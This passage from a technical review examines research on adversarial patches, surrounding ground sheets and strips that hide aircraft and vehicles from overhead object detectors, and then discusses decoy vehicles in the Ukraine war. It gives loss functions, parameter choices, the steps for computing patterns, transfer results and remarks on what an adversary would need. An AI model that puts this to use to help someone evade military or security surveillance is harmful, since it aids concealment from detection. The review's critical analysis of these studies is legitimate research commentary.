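Lian and colleagues say that using the mean makes patches stronger and quicker to compute, though the gain in strength was usually modest. A patch computed with the mean lowered the AP of YOLOv5x, the largest YOLOv5 model, to 73.9 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for the older method. The difference was 14 points against Faster R-CNN, but the older method did better against the smallest YOLOv5 model.

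The following results are for patches on aircraft. Each detector's own reports on the original images again count as 100 percent.

| Detector | Random noise | Patch computed for this detector | Patch computed for YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 47.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 68.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 65.8% |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% | 78.4% |
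| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 86.0% |

The third column gives white-box results, and most of the fourth gives black-box results, where the patch has to work on a detector it was not computed for. Lian and colleagues highlight AP reductions of up to 87.86 points in the white-box setting and 85.48 in the black-box setting, but both figures come from attacks on YOLOv2. The detector under attack often mattered more than the one used to compute the patch. A patch computed for YOLOv5x reduced YOLOv2's AP to 8.7 percent, while one computed for YOLOv2 left YOLOv5x at 78.4 percent. Adhikari's most striking results may therefore be largely due to the choice of YOLOv2, which was the easiest of the ten detectors to fool.

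Lian and colleagues also ran two partial physical tests. In the first, they photographed patches and inserted the photographs into an aerial image, where some aircraft's scores fell from near certainty to zero. In the second, they put patches on model aircraft and photographed them from several angles and distances. They report a strong effect on most of the model aircraft, but illustrate it with pictures and give no success rate.

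### Making the pattern look natural

A brightly coloured circular pattern on an aircraft's wing is conspicuous to anyone who looks at the image. *Rust-Style Patch* tries to avoid this by using style transfer, which redraws one picture in the texture of another, to make the patch look like rust. The method first finds the regions where a patch would most impair recognition, so the patch can be smaller. It then applies a preset size limit to balance the patch's effect against its natural appearance.

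Part of the loss of effectiveness comes from the limit on patch size. In Adhikari's tests on YOLOv2, AP was 5.6 percent with the large patch and 37.8 percent with a patch half as wide. Restricting the texture can also weaken the patch. A program limited to rust-like patterns has fewer to choose from, so its best result can equal that of an unrestricted search but not beat it. Adhikari's muted patch lost much of its effect because of this kind of restriction.

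Researchers are still working on the same trade-off. *VFACamou* (2026), on clothing that hides people from drones, describes adversarial patterns as easy for humans to notice and therefore hard to use. Its program rewards both low detection scores and colours that match the environment. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) restyles a vehicle's surface to suit its surroundings. It reports that the result is harder for people to notice and transfers to unseen detectors and to the physical world. However, the method edits pictures and does not model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint.

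### Detecting the patch instead of the vehicle

A pattern that hides a vehicle from one detector may be easy for another to find. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) added ten existing patches from Adhikari et al. and Thys et al. to satellite images. Their size and placement varied at random, according to IQT, the organization behind the work. Van Etten then trained a YOLO-based detector to look for patches. It achieved an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.999 on 1,029 new images. These contained the same ten patterns as the training images, so this first test could show only that known patches are easy to recognize.

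His main experiment used VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs taken from many different heights and angles. He computed 24 patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans. Many were partly transparent, which he hoped would make them less noticeable.

Without patches, the vehicle detector's mean F1 was 0.55. The patches reduced it to 0.38 on average, with results ranging from 0.25 to 0.49. The reduction tended to be greater for larger patches (correlation 0.83) and more opaque ones (0.76).

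Van Etten trained a second patch detector on ten of the new patches and tested it on all 24. Its mean F1 was 0.68, so patches were about 24 percent easier to find than uncovered vehicles. Large, opaque patches were the easiest to detect, although size and opacity also helped them hide vehicles. A defender who ran both detectors on every image could use a detected patch to locate the vehicle.

The comparison with uncovered vehicles is weak, however, because the vehicle detector performed poorly on them, with an F1 of 0.55 and only 0.43 for trucks. If it had found nearly every vehicle, patches detected at 0.68 would still have made the vehicles harder to find than no patches.

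The patch detector's mean F1 was 0.73 on 12 of the 14 patches it had not seen in training, almost as high as its 0.75 on the ten used in training. This is weaker evidence of generalization than it seems, because all the patches came from the same program and images, and several were close variants of one another.

The remaining two patches nearly escaped detection, with F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.12. One of them also reduced vehicle detection to 0.25, the lowest of all 24. Both were black and white, and Van Etten suggests they looked too different from the ten training patches. Colour alone may not explain why they were hard to detect, since the patch detector scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on six other patches with "gray" in their names.

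An adversary could therefore counter a patch detector with a pattern unlike those it was trained on. The defender could add that pattern to the training set as soon as someone noticed it, but Van Etten leaves open how many patterns the defender would need. An adversary who had a copy of the patch detector could include its score in the loss, much as Adhikari and colleagues included colourfulness. The patch would then have to fool both the patch detector and the vehicle detector, and would probably hide the vehicle less well.

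Another possible answer to a patch detector is to lay spare patches on empty ground. The detector would report them, and analysts would have to examine the empty sites. Van Etten did not test this, but he proposed a related experiment to see whether a pattern in an empty field could make a detector report a full car park.

### Old patches on newer detectors

In *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin, Quaranta (2025) tested ten published patches on YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10. Five of the patches came from Adhikari's team, four from Thys's and one from Brown's. Quaranta trained two versions of each detector, one on real photographs only and one with artificial images added. The test images were 100 photographs of flying drones, with each patch placed at the centre of the drone.

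The three most effective patches were all Adhikari's, but even the best lowered AP by only 2 to 23 points, and by 3 to 10 points for the three detectors trained on real photographs. In a separate test, where the patches may have differed in size, a plain white square lowered the same detectors' AP by about as much.

Factors other than the patches' age could also explain the result. Adhikari's patches were meant for aircraft seen from above, and Thys's for people, whereas Quaranta's targets were small drones in flight. Quaranta also copied the patterns from the published papers and enlarged them, which may have spoiled fine detail. The thesis shows that an adversary cannot simply reuse a published pattern, but it does not isolate how much protection comes from the newer networks.

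Quaranta then computed new patches for each detector, in colours suited to different environments. Some were single squares, and others were repeating tiles that covered the drone's whole visible surface. For the tiles, the program computed the pattern as it would appear after tiling. The table gives the change in recall, in percentage points, for the green versions. When the drones had no patches, the three detectors found 96, 91 and 91 percent of them.

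| Covering on the drone | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single patch, random noise | −12 | −4 | +1 |
| Single patch, computed for YOLOv5 | −46 | −14 | +1 |
| Single patch, computed for YOLOv8 | −31 | −37 | −6 |
| Single patch, computed for YOLOv10 | −1 | −5 | −23 |
| Tiles, random noise | −34 | −23 | −17 |
| Tiles, computed for YOLOv5 | −62 | −42 | −27 |
| Tiles, computed for YOLOv8 | −52 | −51 | −36 |
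| Tiles, computed for YOLOv10 | −47 | −30 | −40 |

Newer detectors are still vulnerable to patterns computed for them. Single patches did not transfer consistently between detectors. A green patch computed for YOLOv8 also worked fairly well on YOLOv5, but a blue one lowered YOLOv8's score by 59 points and YOLOv5's by only 6.

The tiles transferred better, though much of their effect came simply from covering the drone, whatever the pattern. They lowered recall by 7 to 19 points more than random tiles did on detectors they were not computed for, and by 23 to 28 points more on the detectors they were computed for. Tiling is closer to repainting the whole target, so it loses the main advantage of Adhikari's patch, which covered only a tiny part of the aircraft.

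Recent experiments on people found better transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its patches work well across YOLO versions and between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested patterns of irregular cells in a fixed set of colours and found a mean drop in performance of about 0.37 across several YOLO detectors, compared with reference patterns. These results do not contradict Quaranta's, because each of these projects designed and tested its patterns on the same kind of target. To do the same for a launcher, an adversary would need enough overhead images of launchers.

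*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches that had not been computed for the detectors under attack. On everyday photographs, the patches lowered Faster R-CNN's mean AP across object classes from 36.9 to 33.6. The patches and added noise together lowered it to 20.9, and lowered YOLOv11's from 45.7 to 25.5. The comparison does not include noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of these larger losses.

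### From the screen to a real vehicle

Most of these results come from patches that a program drew into existing pictures. A real patch must also work after printing, in changing light and at the camera's distance. Quaranta's review of earlier work reports success rates of up to 95 percent in digital tests and typically 65 to 75 percent in physical ones. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* describes tests in which a small drone filmed physical patches from heights of 25 to 120 metres, which is closer to battlefield surveillance than photographs of model aircraft are.

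More recent vehicle tests do not always include an overhead view. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tests patterns on a simulated car seen from all sides, but from no more than 60 degrees above the horizon. Its physical tests use 1:24 scale models. It computes its patterns on YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and treats newer detectors as black boxes.

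Two projects address the gap in research on overhead images. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes attacks on overhead detectors as "relatively underexplored". *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) covers views from almost straight above and limits its decals to colours measured from real inks.

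Image resolution limits a patch's effectiveness, even with better inks. In a satellite image with 50 centimetres per pixel, a 15-metre fighter is 30 pixels long, and a patch a tenth of that length is three pixels wide. Slight blur from the air or the optics could erase most of a pattern that small. A drone at 120 metres can record the same patch in far more detail, so a pattern that fails against a satellite might still work against the drone.

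## Experiments with adversarial patches placed around the target

A pattern on the ground can be much larger than a patch on the target because it does not have to fit on a wing. But early attempts, such as the patch that Adhikari and colleagues placed beside an aircraft, were weak. Later researchers tried to strengthen the effect by surrounding the target with the pattern.

*Universal Physical Adversarial Attack via Background Image* (2022) proposed placing objects on a computed background image, partly because patches are hard to attach to complicated shapes. The Contextual Background Attack applies a similar idea to aircraft.

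### Computing a pattern for the ground around an aircraft

Lian and colleagues started from earlier findings that patches work better when they are larger and when they are closer to the target. A sheet under an aircraft can be large and touch the aircraft's whole outline without covering any of it. They computed the sheet's pattern in five steps.

1. They photographed a model aircraft on a black backdrop. A program that picks out the most prominent object in a picture then found the aircraft's shape and turned it into a mask, M, which is 1 for every aircraft pixel and 0 everywhere else.
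2. The program kept the photograph, A, inside the shape and put a pattern, P, outside it. With ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the sheet is A ⊙ M + P ⊙ (1 − M). Only the pixels of P can change.
3. It varied the sheet's size, rotation, noise and lighting to imitate real photography.
4. It pasted copies of the sheet into overhead images, beside the real aircraft. Each copy's size depended on the size of the aircraft's box, as in AP-PA.
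5. It ran the detector on the result, adjusted P to reduce the loss, and started again from the second step.

The fourth step puts the sheet beside the target, although the finished sheet is meant to lie under an aircraft. Lian and colleagues first tried to fit the sheet's aircraft-shaped gap over the aircraft in each training image, but aircraft types and camera angles vary too much for one outline, and the pattern covered parts of the planes. With the sheet beside the target, the detector can report both the real aircraft and the photographed model in the middle of the sheet, and the program tries to suppress both detections. During training, the pattern therefore surrounds only the photographed model.

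The loss is:

L = (1/n) Σ P_i(obj) + α L_tv

Here n is the number of objects that the detector reports, and P_i(obj) is the objectness score of the i-th object. The first term is therefore the mean objectness score, as in AP-PA. The smoothness term, L_tv, is a sum over the sheet's pixels, where p_r,c is the value of the pixel in row r and column c:

L_tv = Σ √[(p_r+1,c − p_r,c)² + (p_r,c+1 − p_r,c)²]

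A pixel that differs by 0.3 from the pixel below it and by 0.4 from the pixel to its right adds 0.5 to the sum. The constant α sets how much smoothness counts, and Lian and colleagues chose 1.5 after trying five values from 0 to 150. Too little smoothing leaves fine detail that is lost in printing or photographing, while too much makes the pattern too simple to affect the detector. Unlike Adhikari's loss, this one doesn't penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce.

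### Results on screen and with scale models

The digital results were unimpressive. Lian and colleagues tested ten detectors, again with the sheets beside the aircraft, and scored each detector's detections on the original images as 100 percent AP. In the white-box setting, the sheets reduced AP to between 28.8 percent (Faster R-CNN) and 75.4 percent (YOLOv3). A plain AP-PA patch beside the aircraft lowered AP more than the sheets did for eight of the ten detectors, perhaps partly because the photograph of the model takes up some of the sheet. The test did not cover the intended use, in which a real aircraft sits on the sheet.

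For the physical tests, the team printed the sheets on an office laser printer, stood 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale on them, and photographed the result. They trained 20 detectors and recorded the mean confidence score over the 18 aircraft, counting any score below 0.2 as zero. The following results are from white-box tests.

| Detector | No patch | AP-PA patch on the aircraft | AP-PA patch beside it | Contextual Background Attack |
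|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.022 |
| YOLOv2 | 0.862 | 0.038 | 0.771 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| RetinaNet | 0.988 | 0.603 | 0.899 | 0.000 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.701 | 0.847 | 0.438 |

Ten of the 20 detectors found none of the 18 model aircraft, and VarifocalNet had the highest mean score, 0.438. A detector with a low mean can still find some aircraft easily. *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the shorter conference version of this work, lists the score of every model aircraft for four detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 11 of the 18 but reported four with scores of at least 0.93. The patched results for these four detectors are the same in both versions, so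 the conference paper does not independently confirm them.

For the black-box tests, Lian and colleagues highlight the sheet computed for YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5 model. Seven other detectors found no aircraft on it. They write that all mean scores were at or below about 0.208, which is true of the detectors in their detailed table, but their full results also include a mean of 0.391 for YOLOv5m.

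Transfer depended heavily on the detector used to compute the sheet. A sheet computed for YOLOv2 left Swin Transformer at 0.861 and YOLOv5s at 0.893, almost its normal score. Lian and colleagues suggest that a poor detector gives the program too little information to produce a pattern that fools better ones. This does not fit well with their result for SSD, which is also old and easy to fool. The sheet computed for SSD transferred best, leaving all 19 other detectors at 0.343 or lower. An adversary who doesn't know which detector the enemy uses would want to test a sheet on many detectors before printing it.

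The sheet also hid every model in the team's tests with different camera angles and lighting. But these were small models on paper. At 1:400, a 15-metre fighter is less than 4 centimetres long. At full size, a square sheet as long as the fighter would cover 225 square metres. The tests did not include wind, dirt, creases or the blur of a distant camera.

### Strips and roof patches on real cars

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already tested patterns placed around real vehicles. They retrained YOLOv3 on overhead photographs from the Cars Overhead With Context dataset, then staged the attack in two places. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and filmed a car park with about 400 spaces from a drone at 60 metres.

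Du and colleagues designed two layouts. The roof patch was a single sheet of 1,189 by 841 millimetres. The surrounding patch consisted of three strips on the ground, each 3,200 by 200 millimetres, which enclosed the car on three sides. A driver could park inside the pattern without altering the car. The surrounding patch needs clear ground, so they did not compute one for the car park, where the cars stood too close together.

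The loss for both layouts had the same three parts as Adhikari's:

L = max(S) + δ NPS + γ TV

S is the set of objectness scores in the image. NPS penalises unprintable colours by adding up each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour, and TV is the smoothness term. The weights were δ = 0.01 and γ = 2.5. Du and colleagues computed each pattern using images of the street or car park where they meant to use it and full knowledge of the detector. A vehicle's owner can photograph the parking space but may not have access to the enemy's detector.

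*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, by Woo and Lee (2026), uses the same loss, detector type, and patch sizes. It adds a third layout, with strips on only the left and right sides of the car.

Both teams use two measures. One, the average objectness reduction rate (AORR), applies to digital tests, where a program can insert a patch into an otherwise identical picture. If a car's objectness score is s without the patch and s′ with it, the reduction is (s − s′)/s, and AORR is the average over all the cars. For example, a fall in the score from 0.9 to 0.18 is a reduction of 80 percent.

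The objectness score ratio (OSR) is a car's mean objectness score in video frames with the patch, divided by its mean score in frames without it. It uses means because no two outdoor frames are identical. A lower ratio means a stronger attack. For example, a ratio of 0.25 means the mean score was 75 percent lower with the patch.

Woo and Lee obtained these digital results on the side street. The patches in the table were computed without simulated weather.

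| Layout | Pattern | AORR | Mean AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | – | 56.2% |
| Roof | Random | 29.1% | 20.0% |
| Roof | Computed | 72.6% | 6.0% |
| Three strips | Random | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| Three strips | Computed | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Two side strips | Random | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Two side strips | Computed | 67.4% | 10.9% |

The three strips had the highest AORR, at 85.51 percent before rounding. Du and colleagues had found the same order, with 81.4 percent for the strips and 71.2 percent for the roof patch. Mean AP, however, was slightly lower with the roof patch, so the strips' digital advantage depends on the measure. The strips cut the scores by more on average, but they did not make YOLOv3 worse at finding cars than the roof patch did.

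The same is true of another of Woo and Lee's conclusions. They computed patches with simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of brightness, and concluded that this did not help because it lowered AORR in all three layouts. But those patches also produced the lowest mean AP in all three layouts, such as 4.9 percent instead of 7.5 for the three strips. Du and colleagues support the conclusion better, because they reported a weaker attack by both measures.

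Smoothing helped even on screen. When Woo and Lee removed the smoothness term from the loss for the three strips, AORR fell from 79 to 33 percent. Raising the term's weight from 2.5 to 40 made the pattern almost a single colour and lowered AORR to 47 percent. These patches all included simulated weather.

### What changed outdoors

Du and colleagues printed the patches on coated paper and filmed three cars they controlled. Woo and Lee credit Du's team in their table of outdoor results, and the figures match that team's exactly. The results below, all mean OSR, therefore come from one experiment reported in two papers.

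| Place | Car and conditions | Roof patch | Three strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Grey, parked in sun | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Side street | White, parked in sun | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Side street | Grey, parked in shade | 0.255 | Not tested |
| Side street | White, parked in shade | 0.197 | Not tested |
| Side street | Grey, moving | 0.343 | Not tested |
| Side street | White, moving | 0.286 | Not tested |
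| Car park | Grey, parked in sun | 0.509 | Not tested |
| Car park | Blue, parked in shade | 0.208 | Not tested |
| Car park | White, parked in sun | 0.746 | Not tested |

Neither team tested the two side strips outdoors. In the side street, the roof patch gave ratios from 0.197 to 0.343, the range that Woo and Lee quote in their summary. The patch was much weaker on two of the three cars in the car park.

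The closest comparison between layouts comes from the two cars parked in the sun on the side street. With the roof patch, their mean scores fell by 75 and 72 percent, about as much as the 71 percent in Du's digital test. With the strips, they fell by 57 and 25 percent, compared with 81 percent in the digital test. If the white car scored about 0.9 without a patch, as other cars in the experiment did, its 25 percent drop would leave it at about 0.67. Du and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 when collecting detections, so YOLOv3 would usually still have reported the car.

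Woo and Lee attribute the difference to placement. A roof patch stays fixed on the car, whereas the position of ground strips relative to the car varies with how it is parked and with the camera's viewpoint. A pattern that worked when a program controlled its exact position could fail if the strips are slightly misplaced or the car body hides part of one. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by moving the strips a few centimetres at a time. The outdoor test of the strips used only parked cars, so motion cannot explain their poor result.

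Printing may also change how a pattern looks. According to *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes*, a patch pasted into a photograph does not share the lighting and other imaging conditions of its surroundings, so the program may compute a pattern that works in the edited photograph but not in print. The proposed remedy is to match the pasted patch to the background while the program computes the pattern. However, faulty colours would also affect roof patches, which lost almost none of their effect in the side street.

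Two cars in one lighting condition are also very little evidence for a general rule. The strips worked far better on the grey car than on the white one, and the roof patch on the white car in the car park did no better than the strips on the white car in the street. The surrounding sheets in the Contextual Background Attack did much better in physical tests than in digital ones, the opposite of Du's strips. But the physical tests also changed the arrangement, since the models stood on the sheets instead of beside them.

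Du and colleagues filmed from 40 and 60 metres, though they present their results as a warning about satellite imagery. In satellite imagery at 50 centimetres per pixel, a strip 20 centimetres wide would be less than half a pixel across and the roof patch would be about two pixels by two, so neither pattern would survive. A sheet the size of an aircraft would keep more of its pattern.

### Smaller, less conspicuous and more general patterns

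A larger pattern covers more of the detector's receptive field but costs more and is easier to notice. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, leaving out one of the three strips reduced the area by a third and lowered AORR from 85.5 to 67.4 percent.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) address this trade-off in *Physical Adversarial Background Patch Against Aerial Object Detection Based on Pareto Efficiency*. According to Woo and Lee, the method balances a background patch's effect against its area. A design is Pareto-efficient if every design that is better in one respect is worse in the other. In an invented example, a sheet of 100 square metres hides nine aircraft in ten and a sheet of 40 square metres hides seven in ten. Both are efficient, and the choice depends on how much the owner values the extra concealment. A sheet of 60 square metres that hides six in ten is not efficient, because the 40-square-metre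 sheet is smaller and hides more.

Other researchers have worked on transfer between detectors and on the patch's appearance. *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection* (2025) divides a background patch into two parts and computes each against a different detector, so that one sheet attacks both. *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2025) aims for a sheet that people are less likely to notice. It adapts its patterns to complex environments and reports better results than earlier methods, both digitally and physically.

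*Attack Anything* (2024) makes the broadest claim, that changes to the background alone can fool networks across different objects, models and tasks. If the same background works for unrelated kinds of objects, its effect probably does not depend on what each kind normally stands on. A pattern that worked only by removing signs of an airfield, for example, should do little to hide a dog.

### Do these patches exploit context?

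Several of these researchers describe their patches as attacks on context. In their conference paper, Lian and colleagues support this description with Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that contributed most to a network's output. Their maps showed that detectors used the area around an aircraft as well as the aircraft itself. But Grad-CAM computes each map on one of the network's coarse grids and then enlarges it, so some spread beyond the aircraft's outline is likely in any case. The maps also cannot show whether the ground mattered because it looked like an airfield or only because its pixels were included in the network's calculations.

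A surrounding pattern could work in several ways. It might hide ground that helps the detector recognize the type of scene, or resemble ground where the target seldom appears. It might be so unfamiliar, or blur the target's outline so much, that the detector fails as it would with any gaudy sheet. Or its pixel values might offset the evidence from the target. The loss favors this last effect most directly, since it rewards a lower score and has no term for the type of scene.

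The strips together cover less than two square metres of road, which is a strong reason to doubt that they change the scene context. Woo and Lee suggest that they disturb cues such as road texture, shadows and the layout of parking areas, but the rest of the street stays in view. Lian and colleagues show a photograph in which the detector misses the models on sheets but finds unmodified models elsewhere. All the models share one scene, so the sheets' main effect must be local.

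Random strips provide a more direct test of whether hiding the road explains the effect, because they cover the same ground as computed ones. In Du and colleagues' digital test, random strips reduced objectness by 22 percent and computed strips by 81 percent. Woo and Lee found 21 and 86 percent. By this measure, most of the effect comes from the computed pattern.

The mean AP results are less clear. In Woo and Lee's test, random strips lowered mean AP from 56 to 27 percent, and computed strips lowered it to 7.5, so random strips produced nearly 60 percent of the total drop. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the computed patterns, but that claim is too strong for the three strips when judged by mean AP. Some of the drop may come from badly placed boxes rather than lower scores, since mean AP depends on both. Either way, simply laying something conspicuous around a car seems to have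 made detection considerably worse.

The random control also cannot test whether a computed pattern lowers the score because it contains features of ground where cars seldom appear, such as water or dense vegetation. People may not recognize these features in the pattern. Random noise does not resemble any kind of ground, but a photograph of such ground, printed at the same size, could test this explanation.

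Noise is an imperfect control even for the pattern itself. The smoothness term gives computed patterns broad patches of colour that remain visible from a distance, while fine noise blurs towards a uniform grey. A fairer control would be the computed pattern cut into large pieces and shuffled, which preserves most of its colours and smoothness but breaks up the arrangement.

| What the researcher changes | What a large drop in detection would suggest |
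|---|---|
| Lays a plain sheet of the same size | Hiding the nearby ground is enough |
| Lays a shuffled version of the computed pattern | Its colours or strangeness are enough |
| Lays a photograph of unsuitable ground | The detector uses the kind of ground beside the target |
| Lays the computed pattern, when the other sheets do little | The exact arrangement of pixels matters |
| Keeps the ground next to the target and replaces the rest of the scene | The detector uses scene context |

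Du's team and Woo and Lee tested random patterns, but only in digital images. Lian's team compared its sheets with AP-PA patches of the same size and position, and found that the AP-PA patches barely changed the detector's output. This makes it unlikely that just any colourful sheet would work, but the AP-PA patches were also computed patterns, and the team reports no test of a random or plain sheet. It also shows the comparison only in pictures, without a success rate. None of the three teams tried a photograph of unsuitable ground or replaced the distant scene while keeping the nearby ground.

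The seal experiment is the closest to the last test in the table, but it kept only a thin rim of the original background and did not use an adversarial patch. A proper test for aircraft would keep a much wider band of tarmac and replace the runway, hangars and other planes beyond it.

If a successful sheet works through its pixel values, an adversary cannot infer from its success that the same detector would miss a launcher in a supermarket car park or report a decoy at a tree line. Repeating Du's side-street experiment would be a cheap way to start finding out how such patterns work, because the camera needed only a tenth-floor balcony. The main addition would be three more sets of printed strips, one random, one plain and one with a photograph of water.

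## Reports of decoy vehicles in the Ukraine war

Both armies in Ukraine use full-size decoys, many thousands of them according to the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*, but press reports contain no measurements of how a recognizer responds to them. Most of the figures come from people who make decoys, deploy them or claim to have destroyed real equipment. By contrast, researchers have measured how patches affect detectors but have rarely tried them on full-size vehicles.

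### What the two sides have built

In August 2022, the Washington Post revealed that Ukraine was using wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. A senior Ukrainian official told the Post that Russian drones had sent the copies' positions to ships in the Black Sea, and that the copies had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. A Ukrainian company also built a copy on a truck, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024). A crew drove it around, followed by a second vehicle whose passengers tried to catch informers reporting HIMARS movements to Russia.

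Metinvest, Ukraine's largest steelmaker, first put fake weapons around one of its own plants as Russian troops approached in 2022. By September 2023 it had supplied the army with more than 250 decoys and could make 10 to 15 a month, its staff told the Financial Times (republished in The Irish Times, 2023). The workers had never been to the front and found the specifications of the real weapons online.

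Volunteers make many of the simpler decoys. A group called Na Chasi told the BBC that it had supplied about 160 copies of the M777 howitzer, roughly the number of real M777s that Western countries are thought to have sent. Volunteers from Zakarpattia, in western Ukraine, sent up to 200 copies of the Stugna anti-tank missile launcher to the front.

According to Euromaidan Press' summary of *The Times*, British officials presented a more realistic kind of decoy in 2025. Taskforce Kindred, a team at the Ministry of Defence, prints photographs of real British equipment on flat-packed materials. Up to 30 decoys accompany each real vehicle sent to Ukraine, and officials say the decoys look realistic from as close as 25 metres.

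Nearly all the costs and times below come from the makers or their governments. Metinvest's price for an M777 comes from a CNN report that Metinvest (2023) republished on its website.

| Decoy | Maker | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| M777 howitzer | Metinvest | Under $1,000 | 14 days to build |
| D-20 howitzer | Metinvest | A few hundred to a few thousand euros | 4 days to build |
| Sentinel radar | Metinvest | A few hundred to a few thousand euros | Up to 3 weeks to build |
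| M777 howitzer | Na Chasi | Not given | 3 minutes for two people to assemble |
| M777 howitzer | Reaktyvna Poshta, another volunteer group | $500–600 | Not given |
| Stugna launcher | Zakarpattia volunteers | $78–104 at first, later about $26 | Not given |
| British vehicles | Taskforce Kindred | Not given | Hours to assemble |

Inflatable decoys are lighter. Victor Talanov, a former bouncy castle designer, makes inflatable rocket launchers and Abrams tanks that crews can set up in minutes, according to Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield*. The Czech firm InflaTech has supplied Ukraine with inflatable Leopard tanks, according to Euromaidan Press' summary of a *Forbes* report. The summary also describes a group of Russian T-72 tanks that turned out to be inflatable when a Ukrainian drone filmed them more closely.

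Russia has a domestic decoy manufacturer, Rusbal, and also imports decoys from China. TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields* cites a Telegraph investigation that found the Chinese company Gauss advertising inflatable aircraft, tanks, missile launchers and shelters. Some of the aircraft cost only several hundred dollars.

### Fitting a decoy to its setting

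The BBC reports that Ukrainian crews make wheel ruts around decoy howitzers and set out ammunition crates and toilets. A howitzer alone on untouched grass would lack most of what normally surrounds a gun in use. An officer of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade described firing a real mortar, quickly removing it and putting a decoy in its place. Russian observers then have reason to look for a weapon where the decoy stands.

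Decoys of the Patriot, an American air defence system, need more preparation because a Patriot unit has several large pieces of equipment. Lieutenant Colonel Trevor Alexander and Captain Christopher Burlison, two US air defence officers, write in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a Ukrainian team stays near the decoy and moves the fake radar and launchers from time to time. They add that after a strike, people attend to the wreckage as they would to real equipment, which makes the Russians more confident that they hit a Patriot.

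Some of these measures create scene context, while others imitate the target itself.

| Measure | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible firing position or airfield | Scene context |
| Wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets | Scene context |
| A crew working around the decoy | Scene context |
| A fake radar beside fake launchers | Imitation of each target, and scene context for the others |
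| Correct shape, printed surface or turning turret | Imitation of the target |
| Metal parts or heaters | Imitation of the target's heat |
| Radar reflectors | Imitation of the target's radar echo |

A camouflage net is harder to classify as either appearance or context. It changes the decoy's own appearance and can hide poor workmanship, but it also suggests to an analyst that someone thought the object worth hiding. A recognizer could likewise learn to associate nets with vehicles if many vehicles in its training images were under nets. Ruts and crates beside a decoy also appear right next to it in the image, so a detector could respond to them without using the wider scene.

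Much of this work probably does more to deceive people than to deceive software. In a satellite image with 50 centimetres per pixel, a toilet a metre wide is two pixels across. A detector that processes one image at a time cannot tell that a launcher has moved since yesterday, but an analyst who compares images from both days can.

Plywood does not give off the right heat, so Metinvest added metal to its decoy howitzers so they can imitate a gun that has fired dozens of rounds. Talanov builds a heat source into his inflatables. A heater does not change how a decoy looks in an ordinary photograph or a radar image, and a radar reflector does little to its thermal image, so an enemy who combines sensors may notice the mismatch.

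Russia's decoy drones imitate armed drones on radar without relying on background such as a tree line or runway. Some carry a Luneburg lens, which returns a strong radar echo. According to Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), that echo is close enough to an armed Shahed drone's for air defences to treat the decoy as a threat. The decoys do not need to look like a Shahed. A Ukrainian air force spokesman told the BBC that about half the drones in recent attacks were imitations, some of them crudely made from plywood.

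A ground decoy has to be easy to find without looking planted. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026) describes a dummy launcher that Russian forces left in view near well-hidden real weapons. A spokesman for Ukraine's 42nd Brigade explained that after Russian artillery fires, drone operators search for the source and may stop at the first weapon they find. The Russians also disguised a damaged tank as the one that had been firing, while the working tank stood in a shelter nearby.

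In Torralba's formula, the shelling raises the prior odds that any launcher-like object in the area is real. Operators know about the shelling, but a detector that receives only the image has no information about it. The Ukrainians eventually exposed the dummy launcher, so the case shows how the decoy was meant to work but is weaker evidence that it did.

### How convincing a decoy has to be

Few of the plywood guns at the front could meet the standard for modern decoys that Ukrainska Pravda cites from a French defence journal. Under that standard, a decoy should match the original's appearance, heat, sound, radar echo and electromagnetic emissions, and imitate an explosion and fire when hit.

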